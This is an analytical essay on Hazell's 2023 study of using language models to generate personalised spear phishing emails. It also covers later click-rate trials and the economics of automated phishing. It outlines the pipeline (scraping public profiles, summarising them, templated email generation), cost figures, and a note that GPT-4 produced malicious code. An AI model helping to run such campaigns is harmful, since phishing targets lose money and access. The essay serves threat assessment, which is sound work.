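# Julian Hazell's "Spear Phishing With Large Language Models" (2023)

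## What the study did

Julian Hazell's *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2023) is about using AI to write fraudulent emails. The paper is dated 12 May 2023 and lists two affiliations, the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that works on AI policy. Hazell's main claim is that large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, let a criminal write personalised emails to hundreds of people for very little money. To demonstrate this, he had OpenAI's models write such emails for more than 600 members of the British Parliament, but he sent none of them. GovAI's page lists the paper under a shorter title, *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, with a more guarded abstract.

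Hazell was a research assistant at GovAI at the time and a master's student in the social science of the internet, according to his summary of the same title, written in June 2023 for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit. He stresses that he had no formal background in cybersecurity. If someone like him could carry out key steps of a mass campaign in a few hours, a criminal with little technical skill presumably could too. That inference needs some care, because a person who studies AI for a living probably knew more in early 2023 about getting useful work out of a language model than most small-time fraudsters did.

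### Phishing and language models

Phishing means deceiving people, usually by email, into giving up passwords, money or access. The sender poses as someone the recipient has reason to trust and asks them to do something that looks routine, such as click a link, open an attachment or make a payment. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each message to its recipient instead of sending the same one to many people, as in generic phishing.

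One of Hazell's examples is the 2014 attack on Sony, in which hackers with ties to the North Korean government spear phished executives and obtained sensitive data. Estimates put the damage at between $70 million and $100 million, though the upper figure comes from a December 2014 news report, published before the full cost was known. Hazell's other example is the 2016 US presidential election, when Russian hackers used phishing to break into the private email account of the chair of Hillary Clinton's campaign. Both attacks targeted prominent people, which reflects how much work a tailored message takes. The attacker has to find out what the target does and what the target would plausibly open, and doing that by hand is worthwhile only for a few valuable targets. Hazell wanted to know how much of this work a language model could take over.

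A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write and analyse language. According to *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, developers build one in two phases. In pre-training, the model goes through millions or billions of documents, predicting each next word. Its predictions are random at first and improve as it corrects its errors. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, carefully chosen set of material, partly to make it behave as the developer and users want. Models learn to refuse harmful requests in this second phase.

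LLMs are useful for Hazell's purposes because they are general. Nobody has to program one specifically to write to politicians. A user can give it a page of unstructured text about a person and ask for a letter that uses the facts in it.

### Earlier work

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors, predicted that AI would let attackers send more messages and tailor each one more closely to its recipient. Software might imitate the style of a target's friends, colleagues or constituents, perhaps well enough that experts would struggle to notice. Hazell objects that such warnings stayed abstract. He set out to demonstrate the threat using products that anyone could buy.

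Researchers had already built working systems under much tighter limits. *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (2018), by John Seymour and Philip Tully, described SNAP_R, which wrote phishing tweets. It combined a clustering algorithm, which groups similar data, with a long short-term memory network, an older type of neural network for processing sequences such as text. In a small experiment, SNAP_R produced tweets six times faster than a person did, with a similar click rate (the share of recipients who click the link in a message).

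Seymour and Tully chose Twitter because they reasoned that people expect short and careless writing on social media, so broken English does little harm there. This meant SNAP_R did not have to write a convincing email. They point to the difficulty an earlier program, Honey-Phish, had with email. It wrote to phishers using a simple statistical model of language trained on posts from a personal-finance forum on Reddit. Its English was noticeably unlike a human's, and only two of its 41 emails drew a response. By 2023 the problem of generating convincing emails looked solvable, and Hazell treats this as the main change. He describes the older systems as taking expertise and time to set up, writing poorly and not transferring from one use to another, whereas GPT-4 was for sale to the public.

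Hazell also suggests that attackers had already noticed that language models could help them. The security company Darktrace reported a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks" on its customers between January and February 2023, and linked the rise to the spread of ChatGPT (social engineering means manipulating people rather than machines). This is weak support, because a change from one month to the next is little evidence of its cause, and a count of attacks does not show which ones a language model wrote.

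### The three stages

Hazell organises the demonstration around three stages of an attack, taken from Michael Bossetta's 2018 study of spear phishing as a threat to democracy. The attacker collects information about the target, sends them a message, and then compromises their computer or account. These stages are a shortened form of the cyber kill chain, Lockheed Martin's list of the steps an intruder has to complete.

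In the collect stage, Hazell used a short program written by GPT-4 to download the Wikipedia page of every British MP elected in 2019. GPT-3.5 then turned each page into a brief biography with details such as the MP's party, region and interests. In the contact stage, he gave a model each biography with the same general writing instructions, and the model wrote an email to that MP. Only the biography changed from one email to the next, so once the instructions exist, the six-hundredth email takes the operator no more effort than the second. In the compromise stage, which was unconnected to the MPs' emails, Hazell asked GPT-4 for a simple piece of malicious code. This stage is mostly evidence about the models' safeguards.

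MPs were easy targets to research. Every MP has a Wikipedia page, most of the pages follow a similar pattern, and they clearly set out much of what an attacker might want to mention. An attacker would find less information about an accounts clerk at a medium-sized firm, and it would be less organized. The collect stage therefore shows that an LLM can condense a good public source into usable notes, which is easier than researching a stranger. Hazell also doesn't report how many of the biographies contained mistakes. The UK government paper lists confident false statements among the known faults of LLMs of that period, and an error in a biography would carry over into the email. A later trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), checked its automated profiles of targets and found 88% of them accurate.

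### Comparing the models

To show how fast the technology was improving, Hazell prints an email to an MP written by each of three OpenAI models. Each email claims to come from a constituent who wants the MP to read an attached report. The one from GPT-3, the oldest model, could have been sent to any MP. GPT-3.5's email refers to the constituency and compliments the MP in general terms; Hazell calls it "rather vague". GPT-4's email mentions the MP's earlier career and trade-union family, and gives the supposed report a subject that would appeal to a Labour politician.

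Each successive model used more specific facts in its emails, but the tone improved less. Hazell concedes that a reader could call parts of the emails "exaggerated or contrived", and this is arguably as true of the GPT-4 email as of the others, because it includes more biographical details and more praise based on them. He still takes the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 as a sign of the "astonishing rate of progress" over the previous year alone. His references suggest a longer interval, since the GPT-3 paper he cites dates from July 2020 and the GPT-4 report from March 2023.

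Hazell also tried one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision (he calls it "open-source"). It was a version of Meta's LLaMA with 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Volunteers and companies had begun to fine-tune LLaMA for conversation, and he used one of these versions through HuggingChat, a website for open chatbots. On what he calls a superficial examination, its writing was about as good as GPT-3.5's, but the quality varied. Some emails were fairly convincing, others were poor, and a few had nothing to do with the request. The sample he prints does not address the MP by name. An attacker could still have used such a model, but would have had to read through the emails and discard some, which is part of the work that automation is supposed to remove.

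All of these judgements are Hazell's own impressions. He reports no outside rater, no scoring scheme and no comparison with human-written emails. The paper prints four emails to MPs from a batch of more than 600, and does not explain how he picked them or how typical they are. He sent none of the emails, so he had no click rate. SNAP_R's inventors had measured one five years earlier for a much cruder system, and the 2026 trial measured one on 101 participants. The demonstration also leaves out several steps that a real campaign requires, including getting the emails past spam filters and using whatever a victim gives away.

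The comparison between models has a further weakness, which is plainest in the appendix. There Hazell presents emails from five models, the three from OpenAI and two versions of Claude from Anthropic, and says that they show the greater sophistication of the newer systems. But each model had a different job:

| Model | Intended recipient |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | An associate at a large law firm |
| GPT-3.5 | A director at a very large company |
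| GPT-4 | An analyst at a US government department |
| Claude Instant | A congressional staffer |
| Claude-v1 | The US Secretary of Commerce |

The pretexts and the amount of detail in the requests also differed. Hazell gave GPT-4 names, a place and dates, but included none of these in the request to GPT-3, so it is unsurprising that GPT-4's email was more specific. A controlled comparison would have given every model the same target and instructions several times, and had someone rate the results without knowing which model wrote them. The emails to the MP are closer to a controlled comparison because the type of recipient and the pretext stay the same. However, Hazell does not state that each model received identical material, and with only one printed email per model, readers cannot tell whether a better email reflects a better model or chance.

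### Which model wrote the emails to MPs

According to the abstracts in the paper and on GovAI's page, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both wrote the emails. In the June 2023 summary, Hazell names only GPT-3.5 for this task. In the relevant passage of the paper's body, he refers to OpenAI's models in general, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

GPT-3.5 probably wrote most of the emails. The abstract's price of a fraction of a cent per email matches what Hazell reports for GPT-3.5 and is too low for GPT-4. The average writing time in the summary also equals the appendix's figure for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may have contributed the download program and some sample emails. If this is right, most of the 600 emails would have resembled the GPT-3.5 sample that Hazell found vague, rather than the most impressive email in the paper. The evidence of low cost would then come from GPT-3.5, although the impression of quality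 comes largely from another model.

### How others have cited it

Within months, a UK government paper stated that criminals already use AI to run scams and steal login details, with systems that can, among other things, "generate persuasive spear phishing messages". A footnote to those words cites Hazell's study and a 2022 report from TRAFICOM, the Finnish transport and communications agency. Hazell's study supports the claim that AI can generate such messages, but it does not measure whether they persuade people. Its evidence that criminals were using such systems is second-hand, from Darktrace and from reports of discussions on hackers' forums.

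Academic citations have made stronger claims. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of methods for spotting attacks on computer networks, repeats that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the MPs' emails and adds that the study showed a significantly lower barrier to entry for cybercriminals. Hazell writes, in his discussion of malicious code, that LLMs have "plausibly lowered the barrier to entry" for the less sophisticated. To show more than that, he would have needed to compare what unskilled people can do with and without a language model, but he was the only person who took part in the experiment.

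## Whether the emails would deceive anyone

Hazell calls the emails to MPs "realistic". This could mean that they read as if a person had written them, that recipients would act on them, or that they would work as well as a skilled attacker's emails. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A well-written email can go unanswered, and an email that gets a click from one recipient in ten may still do much worse than one written by a person.

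Hazell's evidence is his own reading of sample emails, which can only show whether they seem written by a person. To argue that they would succeed, he relies on research into phishing by people. For example, he cites *Spear Phishing in a Barrel* (2019), by A. J. Burns, M. Eric Johnson and Deanna Caputo, for the point that recipients are more likely to open and act on tailored messages. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a model's tailoring works like a person's.

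Hazell also made the claim more strongly in May 2023 than in December. In the May version, he wrote in the title that LLMs could "effectively scale" spear phishing campaigns and in the abstract that his findings "reveal" realistic messages. In the conclusion, he described himself as "empirically testing the efficacy of using LLMs to spear phish". He gave the December version a shorter, more neutral title and wrote only that the findings provide "some evidence" that the messages are realistic. The later wording fits the study better, because a test of efficacy needs recipients and the study had none.

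Other researchers have since found stronger evidence for the modest claim. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examines emails that LLMs wrote from public social media data. One group of readers rated LLM emails, and another rated phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The LLM emails scored higher for realism, averaging 4.17 against 3.77. Across 35 LLM emails, readers were also less suspicious of those that seemed more personal. But rating emails for a study is different from working through an inbox.

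### A small trial with commercial models

Two trials published in 2026 counted clicks. Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues ran the smaller one, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Participants stated their affiliation and field of work when they signed up. They expected targeted marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would send phishing emails or track clicks.

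The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The control group received an adapted spam email advertising a research workshop that charged a fee. Another group received an email written by human experts. An automated tool, which relied mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, researched the remaining participants and wrote each of them an individual email. For half of these participants, people checked the tool's work before the emails went out and corrected it where needed, usually by changing a few words.

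In the control group, 12% of participants clicked, compared with 54% of those sent the human experts' email, 54% of those sent fully automated emails and 56% of those sent AI emails with human help. The gap between the control group and the others is too large to attribute to chance. The tie between AI and human experts is much less certain, because each group had only about 25 people. The 95% confidence interval for the automated emails runs from roughly 35% to 71%, and the one for the experts' email is just as wide, so either could be better by 20 percentage points.

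A formatting error makes the experts' result even harder to interpret. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link mistakenly covered the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the large link may have drawn attention, or that an obvious mistake may have made the sender seem human. They also accept that the difference may be noise, which seems at least as likely with so few emails.

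The "human experts" benchmark was also lower than it sounds. The researchers wrote one email and sent it to the whole group, with each recipient's name added. It offered a place on a cross-disciplinary research project, which would suit almost anyone at a university. So the AI matched a good template, but it wasn't tested against a person who had studied each target.

This comparison also raises doubt about whether personalisation, the point of Hazell's demonstration, makes emails more effective. An email with almost no individual detail did as well as emails that mentioned people's own work. Unlike these emails, the control email asked for money, so a better offer might explain much of the jump from 12% to 54%. However, when the researchers asked participants for their reasons, about 40% in each AI group said that personalisation had made them trust the email, against about 20% in the expert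 group and nobody in the control group.

### A large trial with small models

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, worked with 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. They started with only the employees' email addresses. Web searches for those addresses found public information about 4,010 employees, and the other 3,731 could receive only generic emails.

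The researchers ran small open-weight models on their own hardware, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They reasoned that a careful attacker would avoid commercial services, and the university's privacy rules also favoured running the models locally. The models summarised up to five web pages about each person into a profile, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote the email. Most of the emails concerned university business such as conferences and collaborations.

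For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote individual emails to 100 people, picked at random from those with public information. The researcher spent seven minutes on each person, five on research and two on writing. There were also two generic emails: a password-reset notice adapted from the university's earlier training and a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

A week before the trial's first phishing email, all staff received a notice that an exercise was coming, with instructions to delete anything suspicious. That probably reduced clicks. But the university also agreed to let the emails past its spam filter, which raised the click rates. The results therefore describe what happens once a message has reached the inbox. Heiding and colleagues had no such agreement, so their emails had to get past ordinary filters.

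| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate, sent | Click rate, delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by LLM | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, by LLM | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give a headline rate of 10.0% for the personalised LLM emails, but this is a share of emails sent, whereas their other rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the rate is 10.4%. This correction makes little difference, and who received which email matters much more.

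Most of the generic emails went to employees without public information, and many of those addresses may have been inactive, since a fifth of the generic LLM emails never arrived. The paper's appendix has a fairer comparison, for which the researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of the 547 emails delivered, 32 (5.9%) got a click. Compared with that group, LLM personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. The abstract says that it "almost triples" the rate, and the paper's more precise figure of 2.74 also counts emails written by a person.

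A factor of 1.8 is still a substantial effect for small models writing to staff who expected an exercise, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of it may come from the subject of the emails, because each generic email was one text on one topic. People who would ignore a password notice might be tempted by a conference invitation, even if the sender knew little about them.

Neither trial measured what people did after clicking, and a click is an imperfect measure of deception. Some people click out of curiosity and leave when the page asks for a password. An analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, reported in Townsend's *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (2026), supports measuring leaked credentials and reports of suspicious emails as well as clicks.

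### Whether AI matches a skilled attacker

The two trials had different results on this question. Heiding and colleagues found a tie, while in Braunschweig the person's emails got more than twice the click rate of the LLM's. The person's emails got 24 clicks from 99 delivered, which gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 34%. Even the lower end is well above the LLM's 10.4%.

Recruitment and warnings help explain why the rates were so much higher in Heiding's trial than in the Braunschweig one. Heiding's participants had signed up for tailored emails and had supplied facts that made them easy to identify. The Braunschweig staff had not volunteered and had just been reminded about phishing. But within each trial these conditions applied equally to the human and AI emails, so they do not readily explain why the AI emails did as well as the human ones in one trial but not in the other.

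The models and the human benchmark are more plausible explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unlike the 14-billion-parameter model, was among the strongest models of 2024. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than their local models had, although they did not measure clicks. The human benchmark was also harder to beat in Braunschweig, where an expert wrote 100 separate emails, than in the smaller trial, which used one text for everyone. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

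The gap nearly disappears with generic emails. In Braunschweig, the LLM's generic email did about as well as the human one (3.7% against 4.1% of delivered emails). *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of about 9,000 people at a large university, in which LLM emails posing as internal messages worked as well as those by communications professionals. The person's advantage in Braunschweig appeared when the email had to suit one reader, which seems to have been harder than writing a plausible email to everyone.

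Czybik and colleagues treat the human rate of 24.2% as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve. I see no good reason for that in the data, since one researcher with two minutes per email would hardly write the most persuasive emails possible.

The 2023 evidence is less favorable to the models Hazell used. In an earlier trial by Heiding and others with 112 participants, as Czybik and colleagues describe it, GPT-4's emails got click rates of up to 44%, and emails by people using psychological techniques got up to 79%. Those emails were generic, so the result is little evidence about tailored emails, but it suggests that GPT-4 had not caught up with skilled people when Hazell wrote his paper.

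### People with more public information clicked less

The result that matters most for Hazell's MPs is about how much information the models had about each person. Czybik and colleagues split the people with public information into three groups of similar size, by the length of the profile the model had written about them. The rates below are shares of delivered emails, and the generic column combines the two generic emails.

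| Length of profile | Personalised, by LLM | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| High | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

People with the longest profiles clicked on personalised emails about half as often as the others. Personalisation barely raised their click rate, from 5.5% for generic emails to 6.3%.

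Czybik and colleagues think this happened because a model given only a few facts repeated them, which kept the email short and specific. When a model had more material, they say, it paraphrased and went off topic, which made the email vaguer. They support this by comparing the words in the source material, the profiles and the emails. For example, 70% of emails in the high group had very little overlap in main vocabulary with the profile, compared with 65% in the low group and 62% in the medium group.

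These differences look too small to explain why the click rate halved. On another measure, the typical email reused 17% of the profile's text in the high group and 18% in the other two. That share would tend to fall anyway as profiles get longer, because a short email can fit only a limited amount of text. Because the researchers kept clicks anonymous, they could not check whether people were more likely to ignore the vaguer emails.

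The recipients themselves may have differed. Academics with long public profiles probably get many dubious conference invitations, and may have learned to distrust the kind of email that the models tended to write. They were not more cautious in general, since the generic emails did about equally well in all three groups.

Taken at face value, the finding is a problem for Hazell. MPs would presumably be among the people with the most public information about them. He also treated GPT-4's use of more biographical detail as a sign of a better email, but in Braunschweig more material did not bring more clicks.

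But there are good reasons not to apply the result directly to MPs. A stronger model might be much better at choosing the one fact that matters from a long profile. The commercial models in Heiding's trial worked from detailed profiles and still got clicks from more than half of their recipients, although the researchers did not break the rate down by amount of information. Hazell's material was also tidier, with one encyclopedia article per person instead of several search results. Neither trial included politicians. MPs are used to letters from strangers who want something, and their staff handle much of the post, so a message from an invented constituent could be more or less likely to succeed than a conference invitation.

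### Newer models

Current models are far more capable than the ones in both trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the Braunschweig models were small even at the time. Repeating the trials with current models could well produce higher click rates than the original 54% and 10%.

More recently, a Brigham Young University team under the cybersecurity professor Derek Hansen compared scam messages written by AI with ones written by people. The AI messages fooled about 28% of people and the human ones 21%, according to KSL's September 2026 news report *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*. Participants could tell which was which only 52% of the time, close to chance. KSL does not name the models or explain how the team counted clicks, so the rates are not comparable with those of the other trials.

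The Utah team also found that people were 2.3 times as likely to click on a message that mentioned a coworker as on one from a generic organisation. This may help explain the Braunschweig result, since a single relevant detail could make an email more convincing than a long profile would.

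## What the low cost per email shows

*Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* gives a price per email of a fraction of a cent for GPT-3.5 and, in the discussion, "a few cents" for GPT-4. The appendix gives more precise prices, along with writing times, for one sample email from each of five models. The last two columns below scale these figures to 600 emails, roughly the size of the batch for MPs, assuming that a model writes one email after another.

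| Model | Cost per email | Time per email | Cost of 600 | Time for 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Under $0.01 | 2 seconds | Under $6 | 20 minutes |
| GPT-3.5 | Under $0.01 | 14 seconds | Under $6 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| GPT-4 | $0.02 | 40 seconds | $12 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Claude Instant | Under $0.01 | 3 seconds | Under $6 | 30 minutes |
| Claude-v1 | $0.01 | 7 seconds | $6 | 1 hour 10 minutes |

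If "a few cents" means three, the GPT-4 batch would cost $18 instead of $12. Either way, the bill is trivial.

Hazell also writes that a hacker using Claude could generate 1,000 emails for $10 in under two hours. He appears to have extrapolated this from the Claude-v1 figures for one email, since $0.01 and 7 seconds multiplied by 1,000 give $10 and about 1 hour and 57 minutes. The time is probably an overestimate, because a user can send a commercial model many requests at once.

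However, the appendix's prices probably understate the cost of the MPs' emails. The requests in the appendix are only a few sentences long, whereas the prompt for each MP also included a biography and a list of writing principles. Before that, GPT-3.5 had to condense a whole Wikipedia page. Providers charge for input text as well as output, so all this added to the cost, though the total per MP was surely still only cents.

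### How cheap emails could change who gets attacked

Hazell takes his economic argument from Herley, a Microsoft researcher who wanted to explain why so few internet users come to harm when so many neglect basic precautions. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) distinguishes mass attacks from targeted ones by how their costs grow with the number of targets. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's conference talk, the difference in cost between sending five million phishing emails and ten million is negligible once the attacker has the infrastructure. A targeted attack takes effort for each person, so its cost doubles when the number of targets doubles.

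The attacker's reward is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the share who fall for it, and V is the average amount taken from each victim. A targeted attacker has a far smaller N. Herley's example is a spam campaign of 350 million emails that earned about $2,800. If the campaign also cost $2,800, a targeted attacker with the same budget who worked for an hour on each person at the US minimum wage could reach only 386 people, or about one for every 900,000 the spammer reached.

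Better persuasion cannot close a gap of that size. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% fell for targeted ones, which is 4.5 times as many. The targeted attacker has to make up the rest by raising V, which means choosing victims with much more to lose. This works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them. Wealth is concentrated in this way. Fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, according to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Most people have too little to lose to justify an hour's work, so targeted attackers leave them alone, however careless they are.

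Hazell adds that an LLM does most of the labour for each target. If tailoring becomes much cheaper, attackers no longer need such valuable victims, and ordinary people become worth a personalised email. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than they are worth. Software that can read public posts for a few cents per person could make the search worthwhile. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) makes a similar argument about attacks in general and expects them to become both broad and deep. Attackers now concentrate on software with many users, for instance, although obscure programs are usually less well protected.

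The argument is sound if the rest of the work for each target also becomes cheap, since writing the email is only part of it. Hazell's choice of MPs doesn't test the argument, because politicians were already worth the time it takes a person to write an email. An attacker who wants a particular minister's password would hardly mind spending half an hour on the message, and would care more about its quality than its cost.

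LLMs have not made tailored emails as cheap as spam. MIT CSAIL's *The economics of spam*, a set of lecture notes, gives a retail price of $60 per million messages, so an LLM email at one cent costs more than 160 times as much as ordinary spam did. Herley calculates that a mass spammer who could improve results by 4.5 times through personalisation should pay no more than $0.00002 extra per email, and one cent is 500 times that. Herley's limit is so low because the average email in that spam campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent. Tailoring could still pay in a phishing campaign that earns much more per email.

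### What later systems cost

The two trials published in 2026 have fuller cost figures than Hazell's, because their systems also had to find information about people without a Wikipedia page. The systems did different amounts of work, so their costs are not directly comparable.

| | Hazell | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A Wikipedia page | Name, affiliation and field of work | An email address |
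| Research | Summary of one page | Web searches by an AI agent | Summary of up to five web pages |
| Sending and click tracking | None | Part of the tool | A commercial training platform |
| Computing and search cost per email | Under 1 cent to 2 cents, for writing alone | About 4 cents | About 3 cents |
| Time per email by hand | Not measured | 34 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Effort to set up | "A few hours" | 260 hours (estimate) | "Moderate" |

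Czybik and colleagues estimate that 4,010 emails cost them about $120. They spent $20 on web searches, and the rest is what renting a graphics processor for 50.5 hours would cost at $2 an hour. That is about 45 seconds of computing per email. Elsewhere in the paper they mention a budget of $150 for 3,310 emails, or 4.5 cents each, but the itemised estimate is probably more reliable.

Their breakdown also shows how much Hazell's prices leave out. Extracting information from web pages and turning it into profiles took about 30 of the 50 hours, choosing a sender took almost 10, and writing the emails took 11. People also spend most of their time on research, as the researcher in Braunschweig did. When Heiding and colleagues did the work by hand for four targets, research took 23 minutes per target and writing took 10.

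The two estimates of manual work differ by a factor of almost five, mainly because the Braunschweig team set a strict time limit, while Heiding and colleagues tried to collect as much information as their tool did. The machine's running time doesn't matter in either case, because an attacker can leave a computer working overnight. Writing 100 emails by hand took the Braunschweig researcher 12 hours, which an attacker could have spent on something else.

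### Saved labour matters more than cheap text

Heiding and colleagues use these savings to estimate the attacker's profit. They multiply the money from a successful attack by the click rate and by the conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a gain for the attacker. They then subtract five cents per email (four for computing and one for the internet domains used in sending) and the wage the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job.

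For the fully automated emails, the payoff is $136, the click rate is 53.8% and the middle estimate of the conversion rate is 2.35%. An email therefore brings in an average of $136 × 0.538 × 0.0235, or about $1.72, which leaves $1.67 after the five-cent cost. Heiding and colleagues allow one minute of human time per email, so the attacker sends 60 an hour and makes about $100. Subtracting the average US wage of $34.55 leaves a profit of about $66 an hour. At their low conversion rate of 0.6%, the attacker would make $11 an hour less than that wage.

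In the table below, the columns for a 54% click rate show their results for an attacker who could otherwise earn the US average and for one who could earn the global average. They put the global average at $2.25 an hour. The other two columns repeat the calculation with the 10.4% click rate from Braunschweig.

| Conversion rate | 54% click, US wage | 54% click, global wage | 10.4% click, US wage | 10.4% click, global wage |
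|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | –$11 | $21 | –$32 | About $0 |
| 2.35% | $66 | $98 | –$18 | $15 |
| 7.9% | $310 | $342 | $29 | $62 |

The result depends on the click rate and on where the attacker lives. At the lower click rate, automated spear phishing would still attract someone with poor job prospects, but an American with an average job would need a high conversion rate to make it worthwhile.

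The price of generating text hardly matters in any of these cases. The computing for 60 emails costs $2.40. If the models were free, the profit in the worked example would rise from $66 an hour to $68. If each email instead took 30 minutes of human work, the attacker would lose about $31 an hour. Hazell expects falling prices to make the cost of an email "even more negligible". That is true, but it adds little to the threat, and his point about the effort an LLM saves the attacker is more important.

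Heiding and colleagues go further and conclude that phishing with AI is always more profitable than phishing without it. Their comparison is unfair to the human experts because it counts 30 minutes of work for every expert email, although the experts wrote one text for the whole group. Dividing those 30 minutes among the 24 recipients changes the result for the human email from a loss of $31 an hour to a profit of about $48, at the middle conversion rate and the US wage. They also count 15 minutes for each control email, although it was a generic text that anyone could send to thousands of people. As they point out, a single text would work less well on a more varied audience, so AI would probably still have an advantage in a large campaign, but the advantage must be smaller than their estimate of up to 50 times.

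A fairer test of Hazell's prediction is whether tailoring earns more than it costs. Among the Braunschweig staff with public information, 10.4% clicked on personalised LLM emails and 5.9% on generic ones, so tailoring brought about 4.5 extra clicks per 100 emails delivered. At $136 per success, those clicks are worth almost 4 cents per email at the low conversion rate, 14 cents at the middle one and 49 cents at the high one. Tailoring cost about 3 cents per email, so on these assumptions it is profitable against ordinary university employees, though only just at the low rate. This supports Hazell's prediction better than anything in his own paper, but emails could not be personalised for the 48% of staff about whom the researchers found no public information.

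### Costs that the estimates leave out

The conversion rate is the weakest number in these calculations. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for phishing, so they borrowed rates from legitimate marketing: 0.6% for real estate, 7.9% for food and drink, and a median of 2.35% across industries. They acknowledge that the rate for phishing could be higher, because someone who has already fallen for a false email might be easier to exploit than a shopper is to persuade, or lower, because many people who click may notice the deception before they type in a password. The $136 payoff is an industry average that covers everything from useless passwords to large frauds.

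They also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high. Some frauds need a long correspondence with the victim, and Herley (2012) explains in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that people who respond but never pay waste the scammer's effort. An absurd story can help because it puts off everyone except the most gullible. For frauds of this kind, a more convincing email could reduce profits by attracting more people who drop out later. An LLM could also take over some of the correspondence, but neither trial tested that.

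A payoff of $136 might also shrink if many criminals adopted the same method and successful phishing increased greatly. Criminals often move stolen money through "mules", people who let them use their bank accounts. Herley notes in his 2010 paper that if mules are scarce, a larger supply of stolen bank logins makes each login worth less. Heiding and colleagues likewise warn that high profits may last only until people adapt.

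Building the system also costs money. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours, or $16,120 at $62 an hour. If the attacker's alternative is to earn the global wage, they would have to email 9,878 people to recover that sum at the middle conversion rate, 2,832 at the high rate and 45,860 at the low rate. A single campaign the size of Hazell's would be far too small to recover it at any of these rates.

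Hazell's "few hours" covers designing the instructions, gathering the biographies and generating the emails. The 260 hours also cover an agent that can find information about strangers, support for several models, a system for sending emails, click tracking and tools for analysing the results. Hazell's conclusion about people with "limited technical expertise" therefore seems to hold for writing the emails, but much less clearly for running a campaign. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since Heiding and colleagues built their system in 2024, so the same work would probably take less time now. An attacker could also reuse the tool, or buy access to someone else's.

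### Whether criminals have behaved as predicted

Hazell's main evidence of real attacks is the 135% rise that Darktrace reported in early 2023. Darktrace sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious. The rise also came before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Overall phishing counts are no more conclusive. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites industry reports of historically high phishing volumes in early 2025, but a total does not show how many of the emails were tailored or written by an LLM. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures for a large rise between 2019 and 2023, but ChatGPT did not exist for most of that period.

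Researchers who study criminals directly are more sceptical. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined discussions in a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found plenty of interest in generative AI but little disruption of the criminal economy. Skilled people used chatbots much as legitimate programmers do, to check for errors and look up code. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because ready-made criminal scripts were easier to use.

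Hughes and colleagues argue that writing code was never the main obstacle for criminals, which counts against Hazell's suggestion that LLMs plausibly lower the barrier to entry for less sophisticated ones. Successful criminal businesses depend more on dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and getting the money out. The profit estimates leave out this work too. Hughes and colleagues therefore regard laboratory demonstrations as a poor guide to what criminals will do, since an attack can work well for experienced researchers and still be less profitable than the old methods.

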